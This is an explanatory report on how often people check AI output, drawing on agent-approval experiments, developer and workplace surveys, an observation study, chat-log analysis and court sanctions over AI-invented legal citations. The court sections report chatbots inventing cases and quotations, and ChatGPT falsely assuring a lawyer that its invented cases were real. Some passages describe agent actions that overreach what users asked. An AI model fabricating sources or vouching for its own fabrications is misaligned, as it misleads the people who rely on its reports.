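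Fatigue during the session can't explain most of the misses, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. They may have brought the habit of approving commands from other work, or they may have had no reason to care.

Approving most prompts without reading them can also be a sensible way to save time. Suppose that reading a command properly takes ten seconds and reveals 80% of the dangerous ones. If one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, reading every prompt is worthwhile only if a dangerous command would waste more than about 35 hours of the developer's time. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, the threshold is about three and a half hours. Deleting a company's live database could easily waste more than that, but deleting a scratch file would waste a few minutes.

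Developers can sensibly save effort by skimming routine prompts and stopping at alarming ones. Many say they do: 76.6% of the respondents to Salerno and colleagues reported checking requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully. Someone reading this way should catch a clearly dangerous command, but most of Anthropic's testers didn't. Either they had too little at stake to read carefully, or people are worse at spotting danger while skimming than they believe.

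Knowing about the dangers doesn't seem to be enough to make people careful. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Perhaps developers who approve more freely see more go wrong. However, one practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues became more cautious after reading "horror stories".

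If fatigue is the main problem, people should review better when they see fewer prompts. In Yan's experiment, a second group of 44 people had to decide on only ten of the 18 actions, including all seven that overreached. They approved 46% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% in the group that decided on all 18. Fewer prompts brought no visible improvement, though 18 may be too few to tire anyone.

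A third group of 35 people set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. For each kind, they could allow it, forbid it, or have the assistant ask each time. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about an overreaching action, they approved it 67% of the time. This rate is only loosely comparable with those of the other groups, because these participants saw only the prompts that their own rules produced, and Yan recruited some of them later. But choosing "ask" evidently didn't mean that they intended to refuse. Salerno and colleagues similarly warn toolmakers not to treat a history of approvals as a user's settled preference, since it may only reflect that the user was tired or in a hurry.

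## What people say about checking, and what chat logs show

A coding agent that stops for approval creates a record of each decision, but most other uses of AI don't. When an accountant forwards a chatbot's summary of a contract, nobody else knows whether she read the contract first. Researchers have therefore asked people whether they check, watched a few of them at work, and searched chat logs for signs of doubt. Their results differ widely, partly because the methods measure different things.

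### "Always", "usually" and "sometimes"

In October 2025, Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools, asked 1,149 professional developers how far they agreed with the statement "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it". Committing code means saving it to a project's history, often before a colleague reviews it. According to Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), 48% completely agreed. Apparently another 27% somewhat agreed, and 14% disagreed.

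Many people who chose "somewhat agree" for a statement containing "always" probably meant that they usually check. In the same survey, 95% of developers said they put at least some effort into reviewing, testing and correcting AI output, so very few seem to skip checking altogether.

These are shares of people, whereas the check rate, v, is a share of outputs, so the survey is consistent with very different values of v. Suppose 48% of developers check everything and all developers receive the same number of outputs. If the rest check 80% of what they receive, v is about 90%, and if they check only 20%, v is about 58%.

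News coverage can lose this distinction. ITPro's report on the survey, *So much for ‘trust but verify’*, claims in its headline that nearly half of developers don't check AI-generated code at all. The survey found only that about half don't completely agree that they always check it. The headline also presents 38% of developers as saying they don't check because AI code takes longer to review than a colleague's. But those developers were answering a separate question about review effort, and 27% of respondents to that question said AI code takes less effort.

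Sonar benefits if unchecked code looks like a serious problem, and a strict word such as "always" makes the share of careful developers look small. Sonar's summary of the survey also promotes its product, reporting that users are 44% less likely to experience outages caused by AI-generated code. But *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* (2026), a post on Sonar's user forum, thanks the many forum members who took part, and people who join a forum about code quality probably check more than most developers do. The 48% could therefore be too high or too low.

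Checking seems to take up a lot of developers' time. IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026) reports on a survey of 28,945 developers by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. Of those surveyed, 58% said they need to spend more time reviewing AI-generated code or other output. They could need more time because they review more carefully or because they have more to review.

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest survey to ask about unchecked AI output, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, for the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and all kinds of work, and ran from November 2024 to January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). Two in three employees reported relying on AI output without evaluating the information it provided.

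This result is compatible with the one for developers, though it may sound worse. An employee who evaluates 99 outputs and uses one unchecked has relied on AI output without evaluating it, and she also can't say she "always" checks. The two-in-three figure includes both her and a colleague who never evaluates anything.

Survey results also depend on how researchers group the answers. Gillespie and colleagues asked employees how often they had relied on AI to do a task rather than learning to do it themselves. Of those who answered, 28% said never, 23% said rarely, and 49% said sometimes, often or very often. The share who have done this is 49% or 72%, depending on whether "rarely" counts.

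In Australia, 57% of employees said they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy, and 59% said they had made mistakes in their work due to AI, according to a summary by the University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025). People can report only the mistakes they know about, so the true share may be higher.

Answers about trust are even harder to convert into an estimate of how often people check. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, received 30,903 valid responses to its 2026 survey. Libnanews' *Developers* (2026) reports that almost half of respondents said they trust AI when they can easily verify its work, and only 6.6% said they trust it for important decisions.

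Some developers who say they trust AI when they can verify its work may mean that they trust code once they have tested it, while others may mean that they don't worry about code they could easily test, and so don't test it. Developers outside the 6.6% don't necessarily check AI output before an important decision, because some may not use AI for such decisions at all.

Stack Overflow's respondents were also volunteers. Our World in Data (2026) notes that Stack Overflow promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so the results may not represent developers in general.

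Stack Overflow's chief executive, quoted in TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*, calls developers' skepticism "a critical safeguard", but it is one only if it leads them to check. Sonar stresses that 96% of developers don't fully trust AI code to be functionally correct, yet only 48% always check it. These figures contrast less than they seem to, because the 96% includes everyone except the 4% who completely agreed that they trust the code. A developer who mostly trusts AI code and usually checks it would be in the 96% but not the 48%.

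| What people reported | Who answered | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completely agree that they always check AI code before committing it | Developers, Sonar | 48% |
| Agree at least somewhat with the same statement | Developers, Sonar | about 75% |
| Put at least some effort into reviewing, testing and correcting AI output | Developers, Sonar | 95% |
| Have relied on AI output without evaluating it | Employees in 47 countries | two in three |
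| Trust AI when they can easily verify its work | Developers, Stack Overflow | almost half |
| Trust AI for important decisions | Developers, Stack Overflow | 6.6% |

### Who reports being critical

Gillespie and colleagues also examined which employees say they engage critically with AI at work. Critical engagement may involve more than checking AI output. The strongest predictor was AI literacy, or knowledge of AI and skill in using it (coefficient 0.41). Trust in AI at work predicted less critical engagement (coefficient −0.24).

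The result for trust fits the browser logs collected by Yazan and colleagues, in which people who trusted chatbots more opened fewer web pages. The result for literacy doesn't fit as well, because familiarity with AI terms didn't predict opening web pages in that experiment. Perhaps people who think highly of their AI skills also think highly of their critical thinking. But literacy could also help people check in ways that a browser log doesn't record, such as noticing a mistake as they read.

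Gillespie and colleagues conclude that too much trust may make employees less inclined to scrutinise AI. A one-time survey can't establish this, since employees who scrutinise AI and find mistakes may come to trust it less. Employees who had experienced more negative effects of AI at work did report slightly more critical engagement (coefficient 0.06).

Among employees with AI training, 53% said they engage critically with AI most of the time or always, compared with 40% of those without. But 63% of trained employees also reported inappropriate or complacent use, compared with 46% of untrained ones. Trained employees were still more likely to report such use after the researchers adjusted for how often people use AI.

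A trained employee might check most outputs and still remember a few that she let through. Training might also teach people to recognise lapses that an untrained colleague wouldn't notice or consider lapses. If so, a company that trains its staff well could look more careless in a survey.

### Watching researchers work

In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched people use AI so that they didn't have to rely on people's memories. They observed 16 academic researchers, 11 of them PhD students, over video calls. Each participant spent half an hour on a task they had already planned to do with an AI system, such as finding papers or summarising one, and said aloud what they were thinking. Most used ChatGPT. The team didn't tell participants beforehand that the study was about checking.

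Participants often checked when an answer clashed with what they already knew. When they summarised a paper they had read before, they sometimes went back to the original after noticing an unfamiliar phrase or a claim credited to the wrong person. They often accepted summaries of papers that were new to them. But people have more to gain from checking a summary of a paper they don't know, because they are less likely to notice a mistake just by reading the summary.

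Other triggers included bold claims with no reference and lists that didn't match the structure of the source. One participant looked more closely after noticing that the AI had merged two items from a paper's list. Three participants noticed that a long answer cited at most five sources in its text, although the full list was much longer (33 in one case). Two of them investigated, but the third was looking for ideas and did not.

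Whether people checked also depended on the purpose of the task. People looking for literature were generally suspicious and followed links or used search engines. Two of those looking for research ideas didn't check the sources, and one explained that "it's the idea that counts". That is reasonable if the idea can be judged on its own merits, but less so if it depends on a claim about what earlier research found.

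Six participants noticed inaccuracies and accepted the answer anyway. One saw that a summary named the wrong version of an AI model but decided the difference didn't matter for her purposes. Some of the inaccuracies may have been too minor to count towards p.

Six participants, including the one who let the wrong model version pass, postponed checking until they needed the information for their research, such as in a paper or thesis. Checking later is enough if it happens before publication, but Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that the moment to check "may never come". They also cite earlier research showing that information people first accept as true continues to influence their reasoning. A false claim could therefore affect which papers a researcher reads next, even if she removes it from her final draft.

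A successful check could also discourage further ones. One participant, who had received inaccurate quotations from the AI before, skipped the first quotation in an answer and checked the second. She found its two parts in separate sentences of the same paragraph, was satisfied, and accepted the next two quotations without looking them up. One correct quotation is weak evidence about the others, because even if a fifth of the AI's quotations were wrong, she would have had an 80% chance of checking a correct one.

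Nine participants said outright that they didn't trust these systems but used them because they were useful. Evidently, people can say this and still not check every answer.

### How well the researchers' checks worked

Participants often asked the AI for its sources. One participant, working on a new research topic, asked three times and got made-up references in a convincing academic format, along with the same two links, which were only partly relevant. Some participants searched for references in Google Scholar, which was a better way to check whether they existed, but a real paper didn't necessarily support the AI's claim. Some papers had titles that sounded relevant but didn't address the question.

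To find a claim in a source, participants often searched the document for the AI's wording. One searched for "mind perception theory", found nothing, removed the word "theory" and found the passage. Other participants' searches failed because the AI had paraphrased the source or because they couldn't remember its exact words, so a correct claim could look invented.

Checks could also fail because participants relied on another part of the same tool. One participant used a version of ChatGPT connected to Consensus, a search engine for academic papers, and opened a link to a paper on the Consensus site. The chatbot had called the paper a study, but the site wrongly labelled it a systematic review. The participant, who didn't want systematic reviews, believed the label and discarded a paper that might have been useful.

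Some participants compared answers from different AI systems and were reassured when they agreed, although the systems could have made the same mistake. A participant who doubted ChatGPT's arithmetic ran the numbers in a programming environment, which was a stronger check because the result didn't depend on another language model's answer.

Visani Scozzi and colleagues also describe an "illusion of relevance". Chatbots often begin an answer by restating the question, which made participants think that the rest would address it. One participant asked for research about people with a particular impairment and received an answer that named the impairment at the top but reported results for blind people. When participants noticed such a mismatch, they often checked their own prompts first, assuming that the mistake was theirs.

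The study can't show how often people check AI outputs. Visani Scozzi and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't see most quick decisions not to check, because people rarely mention checks that didn't occur to them. They also chose tasks that gave people a chance to check, and a researcher was present throughout. All three features probably make the participants look more careful than they would be alone. However, the session ended before anyone could carry out the checks they had postponed, which could make them look less careful.

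### What people intend to check

People may decide to check mainly when they already have doubts. For *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues asked 1,417 people in Germany about AI answers to search queries on the 2024 European elections. Their conjoint experiment varied four features of the answers at once to estimate how much each affected people's choices: disclaimers about verification, cited sources, the truth of the content, and the topic. Each feature had three or four versions, giving 108 possible combinations.

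Neither disclaimers nor cited sources made people significantly more likely to choose to verify an answer. Highly credible sources made them less likely to do so, whether or not they said they trusted those sources. People were more inclined to verify answers they already suspected were inaccurate.

The weak effect of disclaimers is understandable, because a general reminder to verify doesn't help anyone tell which answers are wrong. The effect of credible sources is more worrying, because an AI system can cite a respected source for a claim that the source doesn't support. Readers can discover this only by opening the source, so a citation isn't as good a reason to relax as the source's approval of the answer might be.

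The content of an answer affected whether people chose to verify it, but the disclaimers and sources did not. In the browser logs collected by Yazan and colleagues, however, the correctness of the chatbot's answer had no detectable effect on whether people opened an outside page. The false political answers may have been easier to recognise than the chatbot's plausible mistakes. Saying that one would verify a suspicious answer is also easier than spending several minutes doing so.

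Knor and colleagues measured whether people intended to check AI answers, not whether they did. A participant who chooses "verify" in a survey doesn't have to spend time checking, so the choice can show which answers seem to need checking but not how often people would check.

People also say they value sources but often don't open them. ITmedia's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」* (2026) reports that 78.7% of developers in Stack Overflow's survey said source attribution is important or very important when they assess AI code or technical answers. Yet participants in the experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Yazan and colleagues mostly didn't open the AI's links. The comparison is rough because these participants weren't recruited as developers, but someone can sincerely value a source without opening it.

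### Signs of checking in chats

Chat logs don't depend on users' memory or stated intentions. Anthropic (2026) analyzed 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from one week in January 2026 for its AI Fluency Index. A Claude model judged whether the user in each conversation showed each of 11 behaviors, such as clarifying a goal or checking facts.

Claude produced an artifact, such as a document, an app or a piece of code, in 12.3% of the conversations. Users behaved differently in these conversations, as the table shows.

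| What users did | Difference when Claude produced an artifact |
| --- | --- |
| Clarified their goal | +14.7 percentage points |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Provided examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the work over several exchanges | +9.7 |
| Identified missing context | −5.2 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |

People gave more instructions for artifacts but showed fewer signs of checking them. With 1,209 artifact conversations and 8,621 others, chance would rarely produce even the smallest of these gaps. Anthropic's written results give the gaps but not the underlying rates, which determine how much the gaps matter. A 3.7-point fall in fact-checking would be slight if people otherwise checked facts in 40% of conversations, but would cut the rate almost in half if they otherwise did so in 8%.

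The gap between conversations with and without artifacts may be wider among users who put in similar effort. Users who refined their work over several exchanges were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who didn't, and four times as likely to identify missing context. Refinement was more common in conversations with artifacts, which should have raised both rates there, but both were still lower.

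Anthropic encourages people to refine their work through longer conversations, but its data can't show that doing so makes them more critical. A longer conversation gives a user more chances to express a doubt, and a single doubt is enough for the classification. A user may also continue the conversation because she has already noticed a problem.

Anthropic offers three possible reasons why people question artifacts less. A polished document or working app may look finished, so people don't think to question it. People may request artifacts for tasks where factual precision matters less, such as designing a web page. Or they may check artifacts outside the chat, by running the code, trying the app or showing a draft to a colleague.

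Comparing kinds of artifact could help separate these explanations. If people test artifacts outside the chat, the checking visible in chat logs should fall most for code and apps, which they can run. If a finished appearance discourages checking, visible checking should also fall for factual reports, where precision matters and there is nothing to run.

Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see checks people make outside the conversation. Its framework lists 24 behaviors, 13 of which it couldn't observe, including considering the consequences of sharing AI output. People may also compare an answer with what they already know without typing anything.

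The stronger checks are the most likely to be missing from chat logs. Someone who opens every source and finds no problem has no reason to tell the chatbot, but someone who only asks Claude to explain its reasoning, and accepts the explanation, is counted as having questioned it.

The logs also leave out people who asked one question, copied the answer and left, because Anthropic included only conversations with several exchanges. They may have used the answer unchecked or spent an hour verifying it.

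### One person in different records

People may be telling the truth about their checking even though their reports differ from what researchers observe. Suppose an analyst receives 20 AI drafts in a month, each in its own conversation. She opens the sources for 12, reads another six without opening their sources, and forwards two unread. In one conversation, she asks the AI to explain a figure. Researchers could accurately describe her checking in several ways.

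| Method | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Asking whether she always checks | No |
| Asking whether she has ever relied on output without evaluating it | Yes |
| Searching her chats for signs of doubt | 1 of 20, or 5% |
| Logging whether she opens sources | 12 of 20, or 60% |
| Counting a full reading as a check | 18 of 20, or 90% |

She might also forget the two drafts she forwarded unread, because they didn't seem important at the time, and sincerely say that she always checks. Yazan and colleagues found a mismatch between what participants said about their checking and what the browser logs recorded.

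A better survey question would ask about a particular output: "Think of the last AI output you used at work. What did you do before you used it?" People would have less to remember and wouldn't have to decide what "always" or "usually" means. Their answers would also come closer to measuring v, which is a share of outputs. If respondents agreed to share their chat and browser logs for that output, researchers could see how often the answers match the logs.

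## Court filings with invented cases

Court orders about invented cases are among the most detailed records of people failing to check AI output. Researchers usually have to rely on people's own accounts of how carefully they check, but a judge who finds an invented case in a brief can order the lawyer to explain under oath where the case came from and what he did before filing the brief.

Lawyers also have an unusually clear duty to check. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who files a legal argument in an American federal court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into whether the law supports it. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a federal appeals court held that lawyers must at least read the cases they rely on, and so confirm that those cases exist.

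### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel (2023) used sworn statements from Mata's lawyers and a hearing to reconstruct what they had done. Steven Schwartz did the legal work but wasn't admitted to practice in the federal court hearing the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed what Schwartz wrote. This meant that one lawyer requested the AI output and another acted on it.

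In January 2023, Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because Mata had missed the deadline under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airlines' liability. Schwartz wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. His firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he had never used and assumed was "like a super search engine". He first asked it to argue his side, then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, which ChatGPT made up.

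The request probably made errors more likely. Castel later ruled that bankruptcy can't pause this deadline, so there may have been few real cases in Schwartz's favor. A chatbot that nearly always supplies what the user asks for will make errors more often when few real cases fit the request than when many do.

Schwartz wrote the brief from ChatGPT's excerpts and didn't have the full text of any of the decisions it had generated. LoDuca read the brief for style, "basically looking for a flow," and for large grammatical errors. He trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years, and didn't open any of the cases. He signed the brief under penalty of perjury and filed it on March 1. The court had given the lawyers an extra month to reply, so lack of time doesn't obviously explain why they didn't check more.

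Schwartz checked some of the cases and confirmed two of them in his firm's research service. He also knew of free websites where people can look up published decisions by citation, and he searched for *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, one of the invented cases, but couldn't find it. Castel could not establish whether this search came before the March filing or only before a later one in April. Either way, Schwartz didn't tell the court about it.

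Schwartz's search correctly found nothing, but he explained the result away. He testified that he had thought ChatGPT was "finding that case somewhere", and that the case might be unpublished or hard to access. Suppose a lawyer believes that a chatbot invents one case in a thousand, and that one real case in ten is missing from the website she searches. If her search finds nothing, she should put the chance that the case is invented at only about 1%. If she believes that the chatbot invents one case in ten, the same failed search should raise the chance to about 53%. Someone who greatly underestimates how often an AI system makes things up can therefore draw the wrong conclusion from a good test.

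That explanation became harder to believe as the warnings added up. On March 15, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it. Castel searched for the cases too, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. On April 25, LoDuca and Schwartz filed purported copies or excerpts of eight of them, six of which ChatGPT had generated.

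Anyone who had read these documents could have seen that something was wrong. The *Varghese* decision starts with a claim over one man's death and turns into a claim by another man whom the airline refused to let board. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish" and noted that reading just the opening passages would have revealed this. LoDuca signed the April filing after Schwartz walked it over to him. A brief that cites an invented case can look normal, but reading the case itself often reveals problems.

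Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and whether the others were fake. It replied that the cases were real and could be found in legal databases, but this was a weak check because the same system had invented them. When he gave the court screenshots of the exchange in May, he implied that ChatGPT had reassured him before he relied on the cases. In June he said that he had asked only after Castel threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the truth. Castel treated the changing accounts as evidence of bad faith.

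On June 22, 2023, Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty jointly on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each real judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. The penalty was partly for concealment. Castel wrote that the record would look "quite different" if the lawyers had told the truth soon after Avianca questioned the cases, or after his orders in April.

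People can miss invented cases even when they know about them. The lawyers defending Schwartz and his firm listed three of the fake cases as authorities in the first version of their own brief. They noticed the mistake and corrected it promptly.

### Three rounds of AI review

In *Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a trademark case, Judge Failla found that 14 of the 60 cases cited in a brief did not exist. Steven Feldman, a New York lawyer, said he had checked the brief three times by asking a different AI system, which should work better than asking the one that made the mistake.

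Feldman testified that he had found cases through Google and then run some of his arguments through vLex, a legal research tool with AI features. Next he used Paxton AI to check the citations, and finally ran the brief "through AI to check again". He admitted he hadn't fully checked the citations himself. He could have used a professional database for free at a bar association library, but said he didn't have time to go.

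Failla found much of this account incoherent and didn't fully believe it. She concluded that AI had made up the cases and that Feldman had never properly verified them. Even if the three rounds took place, the AI tools must have caught little, missed the same errors, or added new ones. If each round had independently removed half of the invented cases, the original draft would have needed about 112 for 14 to remain, but the finished brief cited only 60 cases. Feldman suspected that the automated check had introduced wrong citations, which he had mistaken for corrections.

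A short check by hand would probably have exposed the problem. Since 14 of the 60 cases were invented, someone who looked up five at random would have had a 75% chance of finding at least one. Looking up ten would have raised the chance to 95% and taken ten minutes, assuming one minute per case.

Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant in the same lawsuit, noticed the errors and emailed Feldman two days after Feldman filed the brief. Feldman asked MacMull to "run" a corrected version, which MacMull and the judge understood as a request to check the citations. MacMull refused and reported the errors to the court.

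Two of Feldman's later filings contained false citations as well. In his response to the judge's order to explain himself, he attributed to *Mata* a sentence from an article about the case. Then he submitted a proposed reply brief that cited another nonexistent case, although he had cited the correct one in an earlier letter. He claimed to have put every case from this brief in a spreadsheet and downloaded each one. Failla concluded that he had again used AI and failed to verify the result.

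### A correction after the last check

In *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers*, a Louisiana case that Judge Jerry Edwards decided in May 2026, a lawyer used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write a brief. A law clerk reviewed the draft for him and found invented quotations. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the second version without reviewing it, according to the judge's account, which is quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026). The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the judge found seven quotations in the second version that either didn't appear in the original decisions or misrepresented them.

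The clerk's full check of the first draft worked, but the lawyer acted on a second draft that nobody had checked. When someone asks an AI system for corrections, it produces a new output, which can contain new errors. The lawyer could still truthfully say that a human had reviewed the brief.

The lawyer had just seen direct evidence that Claude invented quotations in this brief, which made another check more worthwhile and should have made him more careful. Judge Edwards wrote that his trust in Claude after that was "difficult to fathom". Perhaps the lawyer treated the clerk's findings as a list of corrections and assumed that Claude had made them all. That assumption would be fairly reasonable with a human assistant, who would normally go back to the real decisions to fix a misquotation.

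The lawyer promised that someone with a law degree would check every citation and quotation in his future briefs before he filed them. Such a check only helps if it comes after the last change. Feldman also blamed a late step for one of his errors, saying that a wrong citation got in during his final verification.

### When each lawyer relies on another

Large firms have more people who could catch a mistake, but each of them may assume that someone else has checked. *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority* (Judge Cushing, 2025) was an Illinois lawsuit over lead poisoning that ended in a $24 million verdict against the housing authority. After the trial, the authority's lawyers filed a brief that relied on a case ChatGPT had invented.

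Mondaq's *AI Court Filing Sanctions* explains how the invented case in the brief got past several reviewers. The lawyer who used ChatGPT was a partner with eleven years' experience. She said she knew other partners, including the lead counsel, would review her work before it went to the court, and they did. But the lead counsel said he didn't consider checking the cases to be part of his final review.

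A second reviewer helps only if the first doesn't relax too much. If two people independently catch shares a and b of the errors, together they catch

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

Suppose two reviewers would each catch 60% of errors when working alone. If both keep up that standard, together they catch 84%. If each relies on the other and catches only 20%, together they catch 36%, much worse than one careful reviewer. The pair does better than a single reviewer here only if each still catches at least 37% of errors.

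The lead counsel argued that only one of the brief's 58 cases was false. If so, a spot check of ten cases would have found the false case 17% of the time, and someone would have needed to look up nearly all 58 to be confident of finding it. But the other side then identified fourteen places where the brief's cases didn't support what the lawyers had cited them for. The judge said these included "non-existent quotes and fabricated holdings".

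*Mata* also followed this pattern, since LoDuca relied on Schwartz to have done the research properly. Something similar happened in Mississippi, where four lawyers on both sides of one case filed briefs with invented citations. Two of them can't appear in that federal district for two years. The Straits Times reports that the judge warned about "serving as a rubberstamp when acting as local counsel", the lawyers who belong to a court's bar and file papers there together with lawyers from elsewhere.

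The Mississippi order, *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, says the court took up the problem on its own initiative. Apparently neither side had reported the other's false citations. Lawyers normally have a strong motive to find mistakes in their opponents' briefs, but those who don't look up their own cases may not look up their opponents' either.

People can also pass responsibility to someone else. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks court decisions and rules on AI, describes a Louisiana lawyer who admitted in 2025 that he hadn't checked the citations in the final draft of his brief. He mentioned a law clerk and another lawyer in his explanation.

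Sometimes the lawyer named on a filing has no part in it. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You’re Out* describes a New York case in which a lawyer let other people use his court account to file papers he had not written, reviewed or authorised. Even a glance at one paper with his typed signature might have caught the line "Here's a revised and more coherent version of the text", which was evidently left over from an AI tool.

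### A check that did not take place

*Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty* is useful for judging what people say about their own checking. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) quotes the order. A New York lawyer had filed two briefs with many invented cases, and the court ordered her to describe in detail how she had written them. She said in a sworn statement that she manually checks case names, docket numbers and citations against the primary sources, and verifies that each case supports her argument.

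Judge Gabriel Gorenstein found that nobody could have checked these briefs manually, because a manual check "would have instantly shown" that each of the citations at issue was fake or inaccurate. The lawyer acknowledged eleven inaccurate citations but blamed typing errors, misread secondary sources and the limits of database searches. Later she suggested that AI features in a legal database might have produced them. Gorenstein concluded that she had used an AI program and failed to check its output.

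His reasoning is strong but not conclusive. Schwartz looked up an invented case, didn't find it, and still cited it or stood by it. A lawyer could do the same with several cases, which would be worse than not checking, but it is much more likely that nobody looked these cases up.

The lawyer described her "typical" process but did not say she had followed it for these briefs. As with survey answers, a description of a habit is weak evidence that someone checked a particular output. But she faced a penalty, so she had a strong reason to claim she had been careful. People answering an anonymous survey have less to gain from exaggerating.

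### Penalties and warnings

By 2026, lawyers had seen several years of news coverage about *Mata* and similar cases. In July 2024, the American Bar Association published Formal Opinion 512, which applies lawyers' existing duties, such as competence and honesty towards the court, to generative AI. Judges generally object to unverified filings rather than to the use of AI itself, and the penalties vary a lot.

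The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer who had used AI to write most or all of a reply brief, had not verified it, and had not been forthcoming when the court asked about it. In *Mercante v. Tarzia*, a lawyer admitted that he had cited cases from an AI tool without checking them (summarised in Greenberg Traurig, *When Using AI Isn’t An Excuse*, 2026). The judge found that he had violated Rule 11 but imposed no sanction; penalties under that rule are discretionary.

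ABA Journal's *Lawyer, law firm sanctioned for citing fake case in lead poisoning lawsuit* reports that in the Illinois case, the lead counsel, who acted on ChatGPT's output by signing the brief, had to pay $10,000 and his firm $49,500. The court didn't sanction the lawyer who had used ChatGPT, although the firm had fired her.

National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) covers the later fee decision in *Flycatcher*. The table lists the penalties in eight of the cases.

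| Case | Date | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mata v. Avianca | June 2023 | $5,000, shared by two lawyers and their firm |
| Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority | December 2025 | $10,000 for the lead counsel and $49,500 for the firm |
| Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue | February and October 2026 | Default judgment against the client, and $38,877.59 in fees and costs for the lawyer to pay |
| Reply brief in the Fifth Circuit | February 2026 | $2,500 |
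| Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty | April 2026 | $2,500 |
| Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers | May 2026 | $1,000 and a three-hour course |
| *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* | 2026 | $8,000 in total for four lawyers, two of them barred for two years |
| Mercante v. Tarzia | October 2026 | Violation but no sanction |

The smaller fines alone may not make checking worthwhile. In *Flycatcher*, the court accepted $575 an hour as a reasonable rate for MacMull's work. At that rate, checking 60 citations for one minute each costs $575. A $2,500 fine would justify that expense only if an unchecked brief had at least a 23% chance of leading to one. Rule 11 limits a penalty to what is enough to deter others, but a fine that would be enough if every offender were caught may not deter someone who expects to get away with it.

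However, the fine is usually a small part of what a lawyer can lose, since she may also lose her job, her clients or the judge's trust. She can often bill the client for the time she spends checking. Most lawyers therefore have a good reason to spend the hour. Those who skip the check probably either greatly underestimate the chance of an invented case or haven't thought about the risk.

The client can lose more than the lawyer. Feldman's client lost by default judgment, without a ruling on its defence. Failla applied the usual rule that a client is bound by its lawyer's actions. In other cases the client may lose little. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who collects these cases, told AFP that some lawyers still win "because they were right on the merits". In *Brooks*, too, the judge granted part of the lawyer's motion.

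Lawyers often say they ran out of time. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026) reports that a lawyer used Claude to draft a motion because of "tight time constraints", and that the motion contained invented quotations. Time pressure is a plausible reason for using AI and for skipping a check, but a lawyer facing sanctions also has a reason to offer it, because it sounds better than carelessness. Checking whether a case exists takes so little time that a deadline is a weak excuse for not doing it at all.

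Lawyers who know about the problem don't always check for it. The firm in the Illinois case had about 440 lawyers and a policy that required anyone who used AI in a brief to review its output "meticulously". Several of its lawyers, including the one who used ChatGPT, had published articles about the dangers of unverified AI output. She told the court that she knew AI could hallucinate but didn't realise it could invent cases.

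Some lawyers keep filing false citations after a court has caught them. Feldman filed two more papers with false citations after MacMull exposed the first. The lawyer in *Jimenez-Fogarty* filed an appeal brief with two invented citations two months after the court first ordered her to explain herself. Her opponent later identified eight suspect citations in another filing. *Atty's 'Fabricated Quotes,' 'Reliance on AI' Panned By Judge* (Clough, 2026) reports on a lawyer whom several courts had "repeatedly" sanctioned or warned for the same behavior.

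These cases show that a professional duty, training and the threat of penalties don't ensure that people check. These measures may still have some effect, because court records include lawyers who ignore repeated warnings but not those who read about *Mata* and start looking up every case.

Sanctions orders also leave out many people who correct their mistakes quickly. When an opponent asks for sanctions under Rule 11, the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing, and if she does, there may never be an order. Some lawyers report themselves. In a Delaware patent case, Judge Choe-Groves writes that a lawyer told the court about multiple AI errors in a brief he had filed, though the court still ordered him to explain why it should not sanction him. Orders like those in *Mata* and *Flycatcher* therefore make lawyers who fail to check look more dishonest than they are as a group.

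### What a rising total can show

Charlotin has compiled a database of court documents with AI hallucinations since April 2023. When AFP reported on it in about June 2026, it contained 1,600 examples from 35 countries, according to The Straits Times. The United States had 1,116 of them, Canada 173, Australia 74 and Britain 59.

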